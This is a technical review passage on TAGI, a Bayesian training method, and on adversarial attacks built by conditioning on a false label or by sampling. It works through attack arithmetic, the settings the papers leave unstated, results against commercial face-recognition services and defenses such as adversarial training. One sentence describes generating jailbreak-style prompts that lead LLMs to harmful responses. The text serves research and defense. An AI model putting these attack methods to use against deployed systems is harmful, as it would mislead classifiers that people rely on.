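Ten classes need four levels of branching, since three levels provide only eight endpoints. If the classes are numbered from 0 to 9 in binary (0000 to 1001), the tree has one branching point on the first level, two on the second, three on the third and five on the fourth. Each branching point has one output unit, so there are 11 in total. The label 6 is 0110 in binary. With +1 for each 0 and −1 for each 1, the four units on the path to its endpoint have target values of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The other seven units receive no observation. The MNIST example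 in cuTAGI, the open-source library for the method, has the same layout, with 11 output units and four observed values per image.

To turn the outputs into a probability for a class, TAGI multiplies the probabilities of the four turns on its path. For a unit with mean μ and variance σ², the probability of the first branch is

Φ( μ / √(α² + σ²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. The constant α is 1/3, so that an output of 1 with no uncertainty becomes Φ(3), or 99.9%. An uncertain output makes the turn less certain. With μ = 0.5, the probability is 93% if σ = 0 and 90% if σ = 0.2. Four levels have 16 endpoints, so six are unused, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities of the ten real classes add up to 1.

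An attacker who wants a particular false label therefore supplies the four values on its path.

### Does it train usable networks?

In principle, Bayesian updating needs each training example only once. After one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images, the TAGI network with two layers of 800 units had an error rate of 3.15%. Goulet and colleagues then repeated the pass, using each posterior as the next prior, until results on a held-out set stopped improving. After an average of 14 passes, or epochs, the error rate on test images was 1.54%. Published error rates for networks of the same design trained with backpropagation were about 1.6%.

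Because of the repetition, each image is counted as new evidence many times, so the variances shrink further than the data justify. Goulet and colleagues compare the procedure to empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data, but they acknowledge that it may not reach the empirical Bayes solution. The outcome also depends on the random starting values and the order of the data. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so many different sets of weights fit equally well, and a single Gaussian can describe only one of them.

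The next step was to try deeper networks. Nguyen and Goulet (2021), in *Analytically Tractable Inference in Deep Neural Networks*, extended TAGI to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. They started with σ_V = 1 and multiplied it by 0.975 after each epoch, so the labels pulled harder as training went on. The backpropagation results come from earlier papers by other researchers:

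| Data and network | TAGI error | TAGI epochs | Backpropagation error | Backpropagation epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two convolutional layers | 0.64% | 50 | 0.67% | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional layers with batch normalisation | 22.0% | 50 | 21.9% | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.8% | 50 | 14.0% | 160 |

These differences are too small to show that either method is better, but they do show that by 2021 TAGI could train ordinary image classifiers of modest size about as accurately as backpropagation. This matters because the attack needs a competent network as its target. Goulet and colleagues list another Bayesian method that did better on MNIST, reaching 1.15% error with fully connected layers.

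The evidence for TAGI's uncertainty estimates is weaker. On ResNet-18, the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was 0.143 with TAGI and 0.082 with backpropagation. Nguyen and Goulet attribute this partly to using one noise level σ_V for all inputs. A version with half as many filters had a much smaller gap of 0.046.

TAGI's uncertainty estimates were also wrong away from the training data. Goulet and colleagues fitted a network to 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. Uncertainty should widen quickly outside the range of the data, and it did with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method often used as a reference. TAGI's uncertainty did not widen correctly, which Goulet and colleagues again attribute to its single Gaussian.

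Amirkhanian and Huber (2025) ran a broader test in *From Overfitting to Reliability*. They trained seven kinds of Bayesian network on six regression datasets with normalised training data, then rescaled or shifted the test inputs and measured the change in the negative log-likelihood, a score that penalises a model for giving the true answer a low probability. TAGI's score changed by 2,734% on average, compared with 241% for the method of Wagner and colleagues. One dataset accounts for most of TAGI's average, and on another the change was only 65%. Amirkhanian and Huber were arguing for their own method, but they found none of the seven reliable.

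### Where input uncertainty gets lost

The attack represents uncertainty in the pixels, whereas training represents it in the weights. Goulet and colleagues tested whether TAGI can carry input uncertainty through to the output and found that it could not with diagonal covariances.

They again used y = x³, now for x between −1 and 1, with unlimited noise-free data so that the weights had no uncertainty. They then gave the input a standard deviation of 0.2. The slope of x³ is 3x², so the standard deviation of the output should be about 3x² × 0.2 = 0.6x², which is 0 at x = 0, 0.15 at x = 0.5 and 0.6 at x = 1. The network's output uncertainty followed this curve closely with full covariances between the hidden units, but diagonal covariances failed to reproduce it with either one or two hidden layers.

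A diagonal covariance matrix gives the wrong standard deviation for the output because it leaves out the correlations between hidden units, which all depend on the same input. Suppose four units each copy an input with standard deviation 0.2, and the output is their average. The output equals the input, so its standard deviation is also 0.2. The diagonal calculation gives 0.1 because it assumes the copies vary independently, so that their variations partly cancel. With 100 copies, it would give 0.02. The diagonal calculation can also overestimate the standard deviation. If the output is the difference between two copies, it is always zero, but the calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.28.

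Ignoring correlations is especially hard to justify in a network with a single input, because Goulet and colleagues' argument for it assumes that each unit receives many independent values. In their simulations with random weights, units were strongly correlated when the previous layer had fewer than about 10 units, and almost uncorrelated when it was wide. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the losses may be smaller there. But trained weights are not random, and the x³ experiment does not measure the effect on images.

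Goulet and colleagues suggest using full covariances for the hidden units in applications where input uncertainty is critical, which means giving up linear computational complexity. An older version of cuTAGI's documentation lists such a mode for carrying uncertainty from the input to the output.

### The Kalman-filter family

Researchers have trained neural networks in this way since at least 1989. The Kalman filter, from 1960, estimates the hidden state of a system from noisy measurements by repeated Gaussian conditioning. The extended Kalman filter extends this to non-linear systems by linearising them at the current estimate, as TAGI does with activation functions. The filter becomes a training method if the weights are the hidden state and the training labels are the measurements. *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (2026) describes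 this method as equivalent to a form of gradient descent.

Much of the later work tries to make this practical. *Using the SEKF to Transfer NN Models of Dynamical Systems* (2026) mentions storing a compressed, low-rank version of the covariance matrix. TAGI keeps only the diagonal. Wagner and colleagues allow correlations among the weights that feed one unit, but not between weights that feed different units. Amirkhanian and Huber point out that this method and TAGI use the same backward formulas. Their own method keeps the formula for the mean but replaces the Gaussians with Student's t-distributions, which have heavier tails.

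The approach is still in use. *Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (2025) applies forward filtering and backward smoothing to a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) is more similar to the attack because it also infers values for hidden units. It works backwards from the output error, using an extended Kalman update to find what each hidden layer's values should have been, and uses these as training targets.

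TAGI needs special software because standard deep-learning libraries, such as PyTorch, do not carry variances through a network. *py/cuTAGI* (Nguyen, Goulet and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that does this and runs on ordinary processors and on one or more graphics cards. Users build a network by stacking layers in order, much as in PyTorch. The available layers include fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, average-pooling and normalisation layers.

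The library also includes a variant called TAGI-V, which doesn't assume a single noise level. Its network has twice as many outputs, and the extra ones predict the noise variance for each input. According to *TAGI-V*, the method infers this variance with the same Gaussian formulas, so computation still grows linearly with the number of parameters.

The documentation names transformers among the networks users can build, but Nguyen and colleagues list attention, the central operation of a transformer, as future work for version 0.2.1. They also plan to add "advanced covariance factorization", which could offer something between diagonal and full covariance matrices.

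## How conditioning on a false label produces an adversarial image

Nguyen and Goulet's attack applies TAGI's update to the pixels of an image instead of the weights, with a false label as the observation.

### The algorithm

The attacker needs a trained TAGI network, an image x and a false label ỹ. Nguyen and Goulet describe the following loop:

1. Set the mean of each pixel to its actual value and its variance to σ_X². The covariance matrix is σ_X² times the identity matrix, so all pixels are equally uncertain and independent of one another.
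2. Propagate the means and variances forward to the output.
3. Observe ỹ at the output, as if it were the true label.
4. Carry the correction back through the layers to the pixels, which gives each pixel a new mean and variance.
5. Take these as the new prior and return to step 2.

The final mean is the adversarial image. Nguyen and Goulet used σ_X = 0.03 and at most 100 rounds for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

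Step 3 represents the false label as four target values, one for each output unit on the label's path through the tree of classes. Suppose the image shows a 6, whose path has the values +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the attacker wants the network to classify it as a 7. The path to 7 runs through the same four units, with values +1, −1, −1 and −1. If the network's outputs match the targets for a 6 exactly, the first three residuals are 0 and the last is −2. The first three observations still resist any change to the image that would disturb those units.

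The path for a 9 (1001 in binary), by contrast, splits from the path for a 6 at the first branch and continues through three units that no training image of a 6 constrained. Their outputs for a 6 could be anything, so it is hard to predict how large a correction is needed. Some false labels may therefore be easier to reach than others because of how the classes are numbered.

### Nguyen and Goulet's case for the method

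Nguyen and Goulet's main claim is that the attack works analytically, "without relying on an optimization process". Each round applies a fixed sequence of formulas, so the attacker doesn't define a loss, choose a learning rate or search for a penalty constant.

They also present the attack as easy to set up. They list eight settings for the three gradient attacks in their comparison, including the learning rate, the step size and the number of search steps. They discuss only one setting for their own attack, σ_X. They chose 0.03 by experiment because it gave successful and almost unnoticeable attacks on all the data they tried.

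The attack needs no separate algorithm because the update that trains the network can also adjust the input. Nguyen and Goulet use the same idea to find the maximum or minimum of a function, by "observing" that its derivative is zero, and to choose actions in reinforcement learning. All three applications show that inference can do tasks usually done with gradient methods.

### A worked example with 784 pixels

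A single linear score is enough to show the arithmetic. It could stand for the output unit that separates a 6 from a 7:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

Each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the weights and bias are known exactly. The original image has a score of 1, and the label changes when the score falls below 0. The attacker declares a score of −1, with σ_X = 0.03 and σ_V = 0.1. As usual in TAGI, the covariances are diagonal.

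| Quantity | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the update | 1 | 0.173 |
| Variance of each pixel | 0.0009 | 0.0008995 |
| Variance of the score: 784 × 0.1² × pixel variance | 0.007056 | 0.007052 |
| Variance of the observation: add 0.1² | 0.017056 | 0.017052 |
| Covariance of a pixel with the score: ±0.1 × pixel variance | ±0.00009 | ±0.00008995 |
| Residual: −1 minus the score | −2 | −1.173 |
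| Change in each pixel: covariance / observation variance × residual | ∓0.01055 | ∓0.00619 |
| Change in the score: 784 × 0.1 × (−pixel change) | −0.827 | −0.485 |
| Score after the update | 0.173 | −0.312 |

Pixels with positive weights get darker and pixels with negative weights get brighter. The first update moves the score most of the way to zero, and the second moves it past zero, so the label flips. After both updates, each pixel has changed by 0.01055 + 0.00619 = 0.0167, and the L2 distortion is √784 × 0.0167 = 0.47.

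The weights form a vector of length √784 × 0.1 = 2.8, so a perturbation of length 1 can change the score by at most 2.8. The smallest distortion that lowers the score from 1 to 0 is therefore 1 / 2.8 = 0.36. The attack's distortion is about 30% larger because its target score is −1 and its second step is too long. The direction of the perturbation is already the best possible, since all the weights have the same magnitude and every pixel moves by the same amount.

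If the loop continues, the score approaches −1 and the distortion approaches 2 / 2.8 = 0.71, twice the minimum.

### What repetition does to the inference

Nguyen and Goulet repeat the update to improve the attack. This helps in a deep network because TAGI's tangents to the activation functions no longer fit once the image has changed, and each new round computes new ones.

But each round also treats the label as fresh evidence, and there was only ever one label. The effect is easiest to see with one pixel and a linear network that multiplies it by a. If exact conditioning uses the same observation n times, then

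1 / (new variance) = 1 / σ_X² + n · a² / σ_V²

In both this formula and the one for the mean, the number of repetitions n appears only in the ratio n / σ_V². So n repetitions give the same result as one update with σ_V² divided by n. In the earlier one-pixel example, where the network doubles its input and σ_V² = 0.01, one update moved the pixel from 0.5 to 0.7. A second update moves it to 0.722, as does a single update from 0.5 with σ_V² = 0.005. A hundred repetitions are equivalent to one update with the label's assumed standard deviation cut to a tenth.

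With many pixels and a linear score, n exact repetitions find the image that minimises

‖x − x₀‖₂² / σ_X² + n · (target − s(x))² / σ_V²

where x₀ is the original image. The first term pulls the image back towards the original and the second pulls it towards the false label. Every repetition adds weight to the second term and none to the first.

*Ensemble-Conditional Gaussian Processes (Ens-CGP)* (2026) discusses the same practice in other iterative methods. It argues that reusing one observation k times is not Bayesian conditioning, because it treats a single measurement as k independent ones. On this view the procedure is a form of regularised optimisation, which explains why such methods depend on stopping rules and damping. *Convergence Acceleration of Ensemble Kalman Inversion in Nonlinear Settings* (2019) also uses the term optimisation for methods that repeatedly turn the posterior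 into the next prior and condition on the same data. Nguyen and Goulet's claim to do without an optimisation process therefore holds for a single round, but is weaker for their procedure, which ran for up to 100 rounds.

TAGI's diagonal covariances make the double counting worse. In the 784-pixel example, the observation concerns only the weighted sum of the pixels. Exact conditioning would cut the variance of that sum from 0.0071 to 0.0041, mostly by making the pixels correlated. TAGI drops the correlations and keeps only the change in each pixel's own variance, which is about 0.05%. When it recomputes the variance of the sum, it gets 0.0071 again, so the next observation pulls almost as hard as the first:

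| Updates | Score with exact covariances | Score with diagonal covariances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| 5 | −0.56 | −0.86 |
| 10 | −0.75 | −0.99 |
| 100 | −0.97 | −1.00 |

After 100 updates, the standard deviation of each pixel falls only from 0.03 to 0.029. This inaccuracy helps an attacker because the image reaches the false label sooner.

The attack still works when the conditioning is repeated, because an attacker needs only a wrong label and a small perturbation, and neither requires a valid posterior. But after many rounds, the result is no longer the most probable image given the stated prior and one noisy observation of the false label, and σ_X no longer describes how far the image can plausibly move.

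### Repeating without counting the label again

Engineers who use Kalman filters have ways to get the benefit of new tangents without the double counting. The iterated extended Kalman filter recomputes the tangents at each new estimate but always starts again from the original prior. *GPL-SLAM* (2025), which concerns mapping with lasers, gives the update in full. In the notation used here it is

xᵢ₊₁ = x₀ + Kᵢ [ y − s(xᵢ) − Hᵢ (x₀ − xᵢ) ]

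y is the target, xᵢ is the current estimate, Hᵢ is the Jacobian at that estimate, and Kᵢ is the gain, computed from the original σ_X². The original image x₀ appears in every round, and the current estimate only determines where to draw the tangents. *The Geometry of Extended Kalman Filters on Manifolds with Affine Connection* (2025) notes that the filter doesn't treat the linearisation point as information, so using the measurement to choose it does no harm. According to *Iterated Invariant Extended Kalman Filter (IterIEKF)* (2024), the iterations search for the minimum of a fixed objective, with one term for distance from the prior mean and one for the mismatch with the observation. This objective is the expression above with n = 1, regardless of the number of rounds.

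In the 784-pixel example the score is linear, so its tangent is already exact and later rounds have nothing to correct. The term Hᵢ(x₀ − xᵢ) equals s(x₀) − s(xᵢ), which leaves y − s(x₀) = −2 in the bracket every round. The score therefore drops to 0.17 in the first round and stays there, and the label never flips. This version of the attack takes the score below zero only if σ_V is less than the standard deviation of the score, which is √0.007056 = 0.084.

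Another option is to repeat the update but weaken each observation to compensate. Researchers who fit models of underground reservoirs do this in a method called ES-MDA (ensemble smoother with multiple data assimilation). *Mitigating loss of variance in ensemble data assimilation* (2025) credits Emerick and Reynolds (2013) with the equivalence behind it. Each round k multiplies the noise variance by a factor αₖ, and the factors must satisfy

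1/α₁ + 1/α₂ + … + 1/αₙ = 1

For a linear Gaussian model, the rounds together then count the data exactly once. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026) explains that many small steps, each with its own linear approximation, handle the curvature of non-linear models far better than one large step.

For 100 rounds with equal factors, σ_V² is 100 times larger, so σ_V rises from 0.1 to 1. The score in the example would again end at 0.17 with exact covariances, but with TAGI's diagonal covariances it ends at −0.01, just past the boundary. Inflating the noise is therefore not enough to remove the double counting from this attack, because each round also loses most of the information from the previous rounds.

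Another remedy is to include the original image in the evidence again. Ensemble Kalman inversion, a related method, estimates unknown quantities from a collection of trial values. Chada, Stuart and Tong (2019), in *Tikhonov Regularization Within Ensemble Kalman Inversion*, view it as optimisation without derivatives and add prior information as an explicit penalty. *Convergence Acceleration of Ensemble Kalman Inversion in Nonlinear Settings* adds prior information through an artificial observation of the unknown itself, because fitting the data alone may produce an overfitted solution that makes no physical sense. An attacker could similarly observe both the false label and the original pixels in every round, so that the original image gains weight along with the label.

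### What the published description leaves open

Nguyen and Goulet describe the attack in less than two pages and omit several choices that affect the result. They have published the Matlab code behind the paper's results as *TAGI_HS_Inference_JMLR*, and anyone reproducing the attack would have to look there for the missing choices.

The attack paper does not give the observation noise, σ_V, used for the attack. In the linear example with exact weights, the movement of the image depends only on the ratio of σ_X to σ_V, so σ_X alone doesn't determine how strong the attack is. Earlier papers from the same group also suggest that the noise matters. Goulet and colleagues tried values of σ_V from 0.1 to 0.4 when training on MNIST, and in their 2021 study of convolutional networks Nguyen and Goulet named the initial σ_V as the main setting that still needed adjusting. The noise schedule in that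 study ended at about 0.28 after 50 epochs. If the attack uses the noise level left over from training, σ_V could be near that figure.

Uncertain weights have a similar effect to observation noise. Suppose each weight in the example had a standard deviation of 0.01, 100 pixels were fully bright and the rest were black. The weights would then add about 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 to the variance of the observation, as much as σ_V does, and the first update would lower the score only to 0.48.

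**A stopping rule.** The limit of 100 is a maximum, which suggests that the loop can end earlier, but Nguyen and Goulet give no criterion. An attack has no held-out data to guide it, as training does, so the natural rule would be to stop as soon as the label changes. The example shows how much the choice matters, again with σ_X = 0.03 and diagonal covariances:

| σ_V | Update at which the label flips | L2 distortion at that point | L2 distortion after 100 updates |
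|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

More noise shortens each step, so an attacker who stops at the first success ends up closer to the minimum distortion of 0.36 but needs more rounds. An attacker who always runs all 100 rounds produces about twice the necessary distortion at the three lower noise levels.

Nguyen and Goulet say that σ_X controls the amount of change, but it does not cap it, and the attack has no equivalent of PGD's projection step. If the weights in the example were ±0.01 instead of ±0.1, the label would flip at update 99. Every pixel would have moved by about 0.13, more than four times σ_X, and the L2 distortion would be about 3.6. In their experiment on finding a function's extremes, repeated inference with σ_X = 0.01 moved the input from 0.25 to 0.965, more than 70 times σ_X.

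Nguyen and Goulet list a minimum pixel value of 0 and a maximum of 1 for the gradient attacks, but mention no clipping for their own. A Gaussian is unbounded, so the update can push a black pixel below 0. This matters for MNIST, where most of each image is black. Suppose 300 of the 784 pixels in the example are black and have positive weights, so the attack makes all 300 pixel values negative. Resetting them to 0 after the second update raises the score by 300 × 0.1 × 0.0167 = 0.50, from −0.31 to 0.19, and the original label returns. If the attacker instead clips the image after every update, later updates can compensate, and the label flips at the third update.

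The pixel scale is also unstated. In the 2021 study, Nguyen and Goulet scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and subtracted the mean of the data. If the attack used the same preprocessing, σ_X = 0.03 would correspond to about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and the clipping limits would have to shift by the same mean.

**The label for a non-targeted attack.** A gradient attack can raise the loss for the correct label, but conditioning requires an observation, so the attacker has to choose a false label even when any wrong answer will do. Nguyen and Goulet report results for non-targeted attacks but say only that the goal is to fool the network, not how they chose the label. They could have picked one at random, taken the wrong label the network considered most likely, or tried all nine and kept the best result. Trying all nine would give the attack more chances to succeed and a smaller distortion,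 but would take up to nine times the computation. With the tree of classes, an attacker could use less computation by observing the opposite sign at just one unit on the correct label's path, ideally the one whose output is closest to zero.

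## The case for sampling adversarial examples from a distribution

The conditioning attack produces a mean and a variance for every pixel but uses only the means. Other researchers want the whole distribution. They argue that one image usually has many adversarial versions, and that a distribution can describe all of them, whereas an ordinary attack finds one. They don't expect probability to replace gradients, which all their methods use.

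### Closeness times agreement

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the "semantics-aware" attack in 2023, write the probability density of an altered image x′ as a product of two factors:

p(x′) ∝ exp(−c₁ · D(x₀, x′)) × exp(−c₂ · f(x′, t))

D is the distance from the original image x₀, and f is the classifier's loss for the target label t. The first factor is large for images close to the original, and the second is large for images that the classifier assigns to the target label. The ∝ sign means that the formula omits the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, which a sampler never has to compute.

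Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. The most probable image, called the mode, is therefore the one that minimises

c₁ · D(x₀, x′) + c₂ · f(x′, t)

If the distance is squared L2 and the loss is Carlini and Wagner's, this is the Carlini–Wagner objective with c = c₂/c₁. Squared L2 distance also makes the first factor a Gaussian centred on the original image, with variance 1/(2c₁) for each pixel. This Gaussian is the conditioning attack's prior if c₁ = 1/(2σ_X²), so σ_X = 0.03 corresponds to c₁ ≈ 556.

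A typical sample can be very different from the mode. In the earlier 784-pixel example, one update with σ_X = 0.03 and σ_V = 0.1 gives a most probable image with an L2 distortion of 0.30 and a score of 0.17, which is just short of getting the wrong label. A random sample from the same posterior, with exact covariances, has an L2 distortion of about 0.89 because it includes noise in all 784 pixels. Its score has a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.064, so only about one sample in 275 gets the wrong label. An attacker who samples therefore has to discard failures or give the target label more weight.

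### How to draw the samples

Langevin Monte Carlo draws samples by adding noise to gradient descent. With L for the sum above and z for fresh standard Gaussian noise, it repeats

x ← clip( x − (ε²/2) · ∇L(x) + ε · z ) to the range 0 to 1

Without the noise in the last term, this is ordinary gradient descent on the penalised objective. The noise stops the image from settling at the minimum. For example, if only the closeness factor acts on a pixel, with c₁ = 556 and ε = 0.01, each step moves the pixel 5.6% of the way back to its original value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the long run, these two effects balance and the pixel's standard deviation is 0.0304, close to the intended 0.03.

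Zhang and colleagues' first theorem is that Langevin Monte Carlo, applied to Szegedy and colleagues' penalised problem, samples from the product distribution. The proof uses a known result about where the procedure converges, so a short run gives only approximate samples. The theorem also doesn't imply that noise-free attacks such as PGD sample from any distribution.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the image a momentum as well as a position, like a puck sliding over a surface whose height is −log p. It picks a random momentum, uses the gradient to simulate the motion for several steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. It usually explores a distribution faster than a random walk.

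A local approximation gives a closed-form update. Suppose the closeness factor is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and replace f with its tangent at μ. The product is then also Gaussian, with

new mean = μ − c₂ · Σ · ∇f(μ)

new covariance = Σ

This is the core of Zhang and colleagues' second theorem. The approximation is good if Σ is small enough for f to be nearly linear over the relevant range. A linear term shifts a Gaussian without narrowing it, so the covariance doesn't change. The formula needs no search, but it contains the gradient of the classifier's loss.

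### Designing noise from exact moments

An attacker can also choose a distribution of noise and calculate what it will do to the network. In 2018, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem, in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, derived exact formulas for a network with one ReLU layer between two linear layers. If a hidden unit's input is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after ReLU is

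μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For μ = −0.1 and σ = 0.2 this gives the 0.040 that TAGI's tangent rounds to zero. The formula for the output variance also includes the correlations between hidden units, which TAGI drops, but it is exact only if the input has mean zero and the first layer has no biases.

For deeper networks, the researchers keep one ReLU layer and replace everything before and after it with linear approximations. They checked this on LeNet, a small digit classifier, by simulating 75,000 noisy inputs. Around one MNIST image, the simulated mean was within 10% of the formula's for seven of the ten class scores, and the worst ratio was 0.58. The formula overestimated the variance by a factor of roughly two. The means were accurate enough to predict how often AlexNet's labels would change under a fixed perturbation that other researchers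 had built to fool a network on many images. The formula predicted changes for 38.62% of the ImageNet validation images, and the measured figure was 38.70%.

To attack LeNet, Bibi and colleagues searched for a noise mean and variance that would make the target class's expected score higher than any other class's. They let the mean shift each pixel by up to 30 of the 255 brightness steps and limited the standard deviation to 1.4 steps. They made LeNet classify a 9 as a 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8, and confirmed the labels by sampling from the noise. In a non-targeted version, they altered a random 4% of the pixels for LeNet and 2% for AlexNet.

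The method still needs an optimiser to find the noise, and it still needs derivatives because its linear approximations come from the network's Jacobians. The samples also differ very little from one another, since the shift can be about 20 times larger than the random part. Bibi and colleagues showed only a few images and gave neither a success rate nor a running time for the attack. Reusing 250 linear approximations across 5,000 images reduces computation but made the predictions less accurate. The simulated means were 1.06 to 1.96 times the predicted ones, compared with 0.98 to 1.00 when every image had its own approximation.

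### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo attack

In *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) aim to produce a sequence of adversarial examples in one run. Their closeness factor is uniform within the distortion limit and zero outside it. Within the limit, the attack favours images with a high loss for the correct label.

They describe the fast gradient sign method and its relatives as special cases of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that use the current gradient as the momentum and accept every move. In this view, PGD with random starting points is the same as running several independent chains. Their own attack builds momentum from a running average of past gradients, adjusts the step size for each pixel, and accepts or rejects the result after a set number of steps.

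The published algorithm is only loosely a sampler. Standard Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a new random momentum for each round, but this algorithm resets the momentum to zero, so only the decision to accept or reject remains random. Nothing then guarantees that the images follow the stated distribution, and Wang and colleagues call the sequence an approximate Markov chain.

They tested non-targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 2/255 and 100 iterations. The last two columns separate the effect of the new step rule from that of adding a second sampling round:

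| Network attacked | PGD | PGD with momentum | New step rule | New step rule, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| VGG16 | 80.6% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 93.3% |
| ResNeXt29 | 96.6% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 95.3% | 97.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |

The second round helped a lot on VGG16 and made almost no difference elsewhere. The attack was better than PGD with momentum at fooling networks it had not been built on. Its examples made on ResNet32 fooled DenseNet121 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.0% for PGD. But the new step rule reached 64.1% without the second round, so most of this gain came from better optimisation.

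Wang and colleagues used this variety in a test of commercial face-recognition services. They produced five altered images for each of ten people and counted a success only if all five fooled the service. The attack succeeded for eight people on Clarifai's service, two on Amazon's and one on Microsoft's. Each iteration requires a gradient, as in PGD, so the main drawback of producing a sequence at equal iteration counts is that each round has fewer steps.

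### Learning what counts as close

Gaussian closeness treats all pixel changes of the same size alike. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a generative model, a network that learns a distribution of images. For MNIST, they trained one on shifted, rotated and warped copies of a single digit. For ImageNet, they took a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image over many small steps, and fine-tuned it on a single photograph. At each step, the closed-form update nudges the image towards a wrong label. The pixels can change a lot as long as the result still looks like a version of the original.

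The MNIST experiment had 1,800 targeted attacks on a classifier trained to resist PGD. The researchers tuned each method so that people still recognised about 90% of the altered digits:

| Method | Success on the attacked network | Success on an undefended network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.3% | 15.1% |
| Sampling, Gaussian closeness | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Sampling, learned closeness | 100% | 61.4% |

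The procedure produces the 100% by discarding every sample that fails. The second column is better evidence, because the attack did not use that network's outputs to choose samples. Sampling did only slightly better than PGD with Gaussian closeness, but much better when the researchers changed the definition of closeness.

Zhang and colleagues measured realism on ImageNet by showing people an original photograph beside its altered copy and asking which one a computer had modified. People chose wrongly 25% to 31% of the time, compared with 3% to 17% for four attacks that change colour or texture. An error rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The attack fooled the target network on 84.5% to 91.3% of photographs, compared with 90.4% to 94.2% for the other four. Putting more weight on the wrong label raised the success rate but made the images less realistic. The method needs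 the classifier's gradient at every step. It also needs a separately trained or fine-tuned model for each image, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is time-consuming.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, widened the distribution from one photograph to many pictures of the same object, such as a particular corgi in different poses and places. They made 780 targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, drawing up to ten samples for each and keeping the best:

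| Samples drawn | Distribution around one photograph | Distribution around 30 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 96.3% |
| 10 | 59.2% | 97.8% |

If every draw in the middle column had an independent 26% chance of success, at least one of ten draws would succeed 95% of the time. The actual figure of 59% suggests that some combinations of photograph and target almost never work, however often the attacker samples. The wider distribution largely avoids this problem, and people rated its images as more faithful to the original object. But it avoids the problem by creating a new picture of the object instead of slightly altering a given image, so an attacker who has to alter one particular photograph cannot use it.

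### Is one example enough?

One objection to sampling is that an attacker needs only one adversarial example. The mode of the distribution is already one if the target label has enough weight, and gradient attacks are good at finding it. Drawing more samples takes more computation, and with Gaussian closeness each sample adds noise that doesn't help the attack. Keeping the best of several samples raises the success rate, but an attacker can also restart PGD from several random points.

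Defenders have better reasons to want many examples. In adversarial training, they generate altered images during training and teach the network to label them correctly, but a network trained on only one kind of alteration may remain vulnerable to others. Wang and colleagues designed a version of adversarial training that takes a few sampling steps between weight updates, continuing from where the previous steps ended. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet-34 trained this way classified 53.3% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 48.4% after standard PGD training, and training took 672 minutes instead of 2,602. On ImageNet, training was also about three times faster, but the network was slightly less robust, with 35.9% accuracy under attack compared with 36.9%. The method also changes the loss function, so sampling may not explain all of the improvement.

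The idea has spread beyond images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a Langevin sampler to draw the perturbations for adversarial training. For language models, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses a diffusion model to generate many prompts that could lead to each harmful response, then keeps the prompts most likely to work. These prompts had an average similarity of 0.178 on a scale where 1 means identical, the lowest of the attack methods compared.

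Distributions also matter for measuring robustness. The closest adversarial example shows how near an error is, but not how common errors are nearby. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, study "probabilistic robustness", the probability that the classifier is still right after a random perturbation drawn from the closeness factor. They prove a lower bound, which simplifies to

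probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss under random perturbations) / (smallest loss of any misclassified image)

With cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, because the model gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees a robustness of at least about 90%.

The average in this bound is over random perturbations, not adversarial ones. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir estimate it from adversarial samples by giving less weight to those with a high loss. They replace the exact weights, which would effectively remove the hardest images from training, with weights that vary much less with the loss. Two images whose losses differ by 5 get weights that differ by about 0.5%, so in practice the method is close to ordinary adversarial training on Langevin samples.

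This kind of training improved average-case robustness but reduced worst-case robustness compared with PGD training. On CIFAR-100 with a large network, probabilistic robustness at the highest noise level rose from 59.0% to 67.1%, while accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 24.0% to 17.3%. On CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, probabilistic robustness rose from 77.0% to 80.6% and accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. This kind of training suits a defender who is worried about random disturbances, but PGD training still protects better against an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

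## Whether a conditioning step differs from a gradient step

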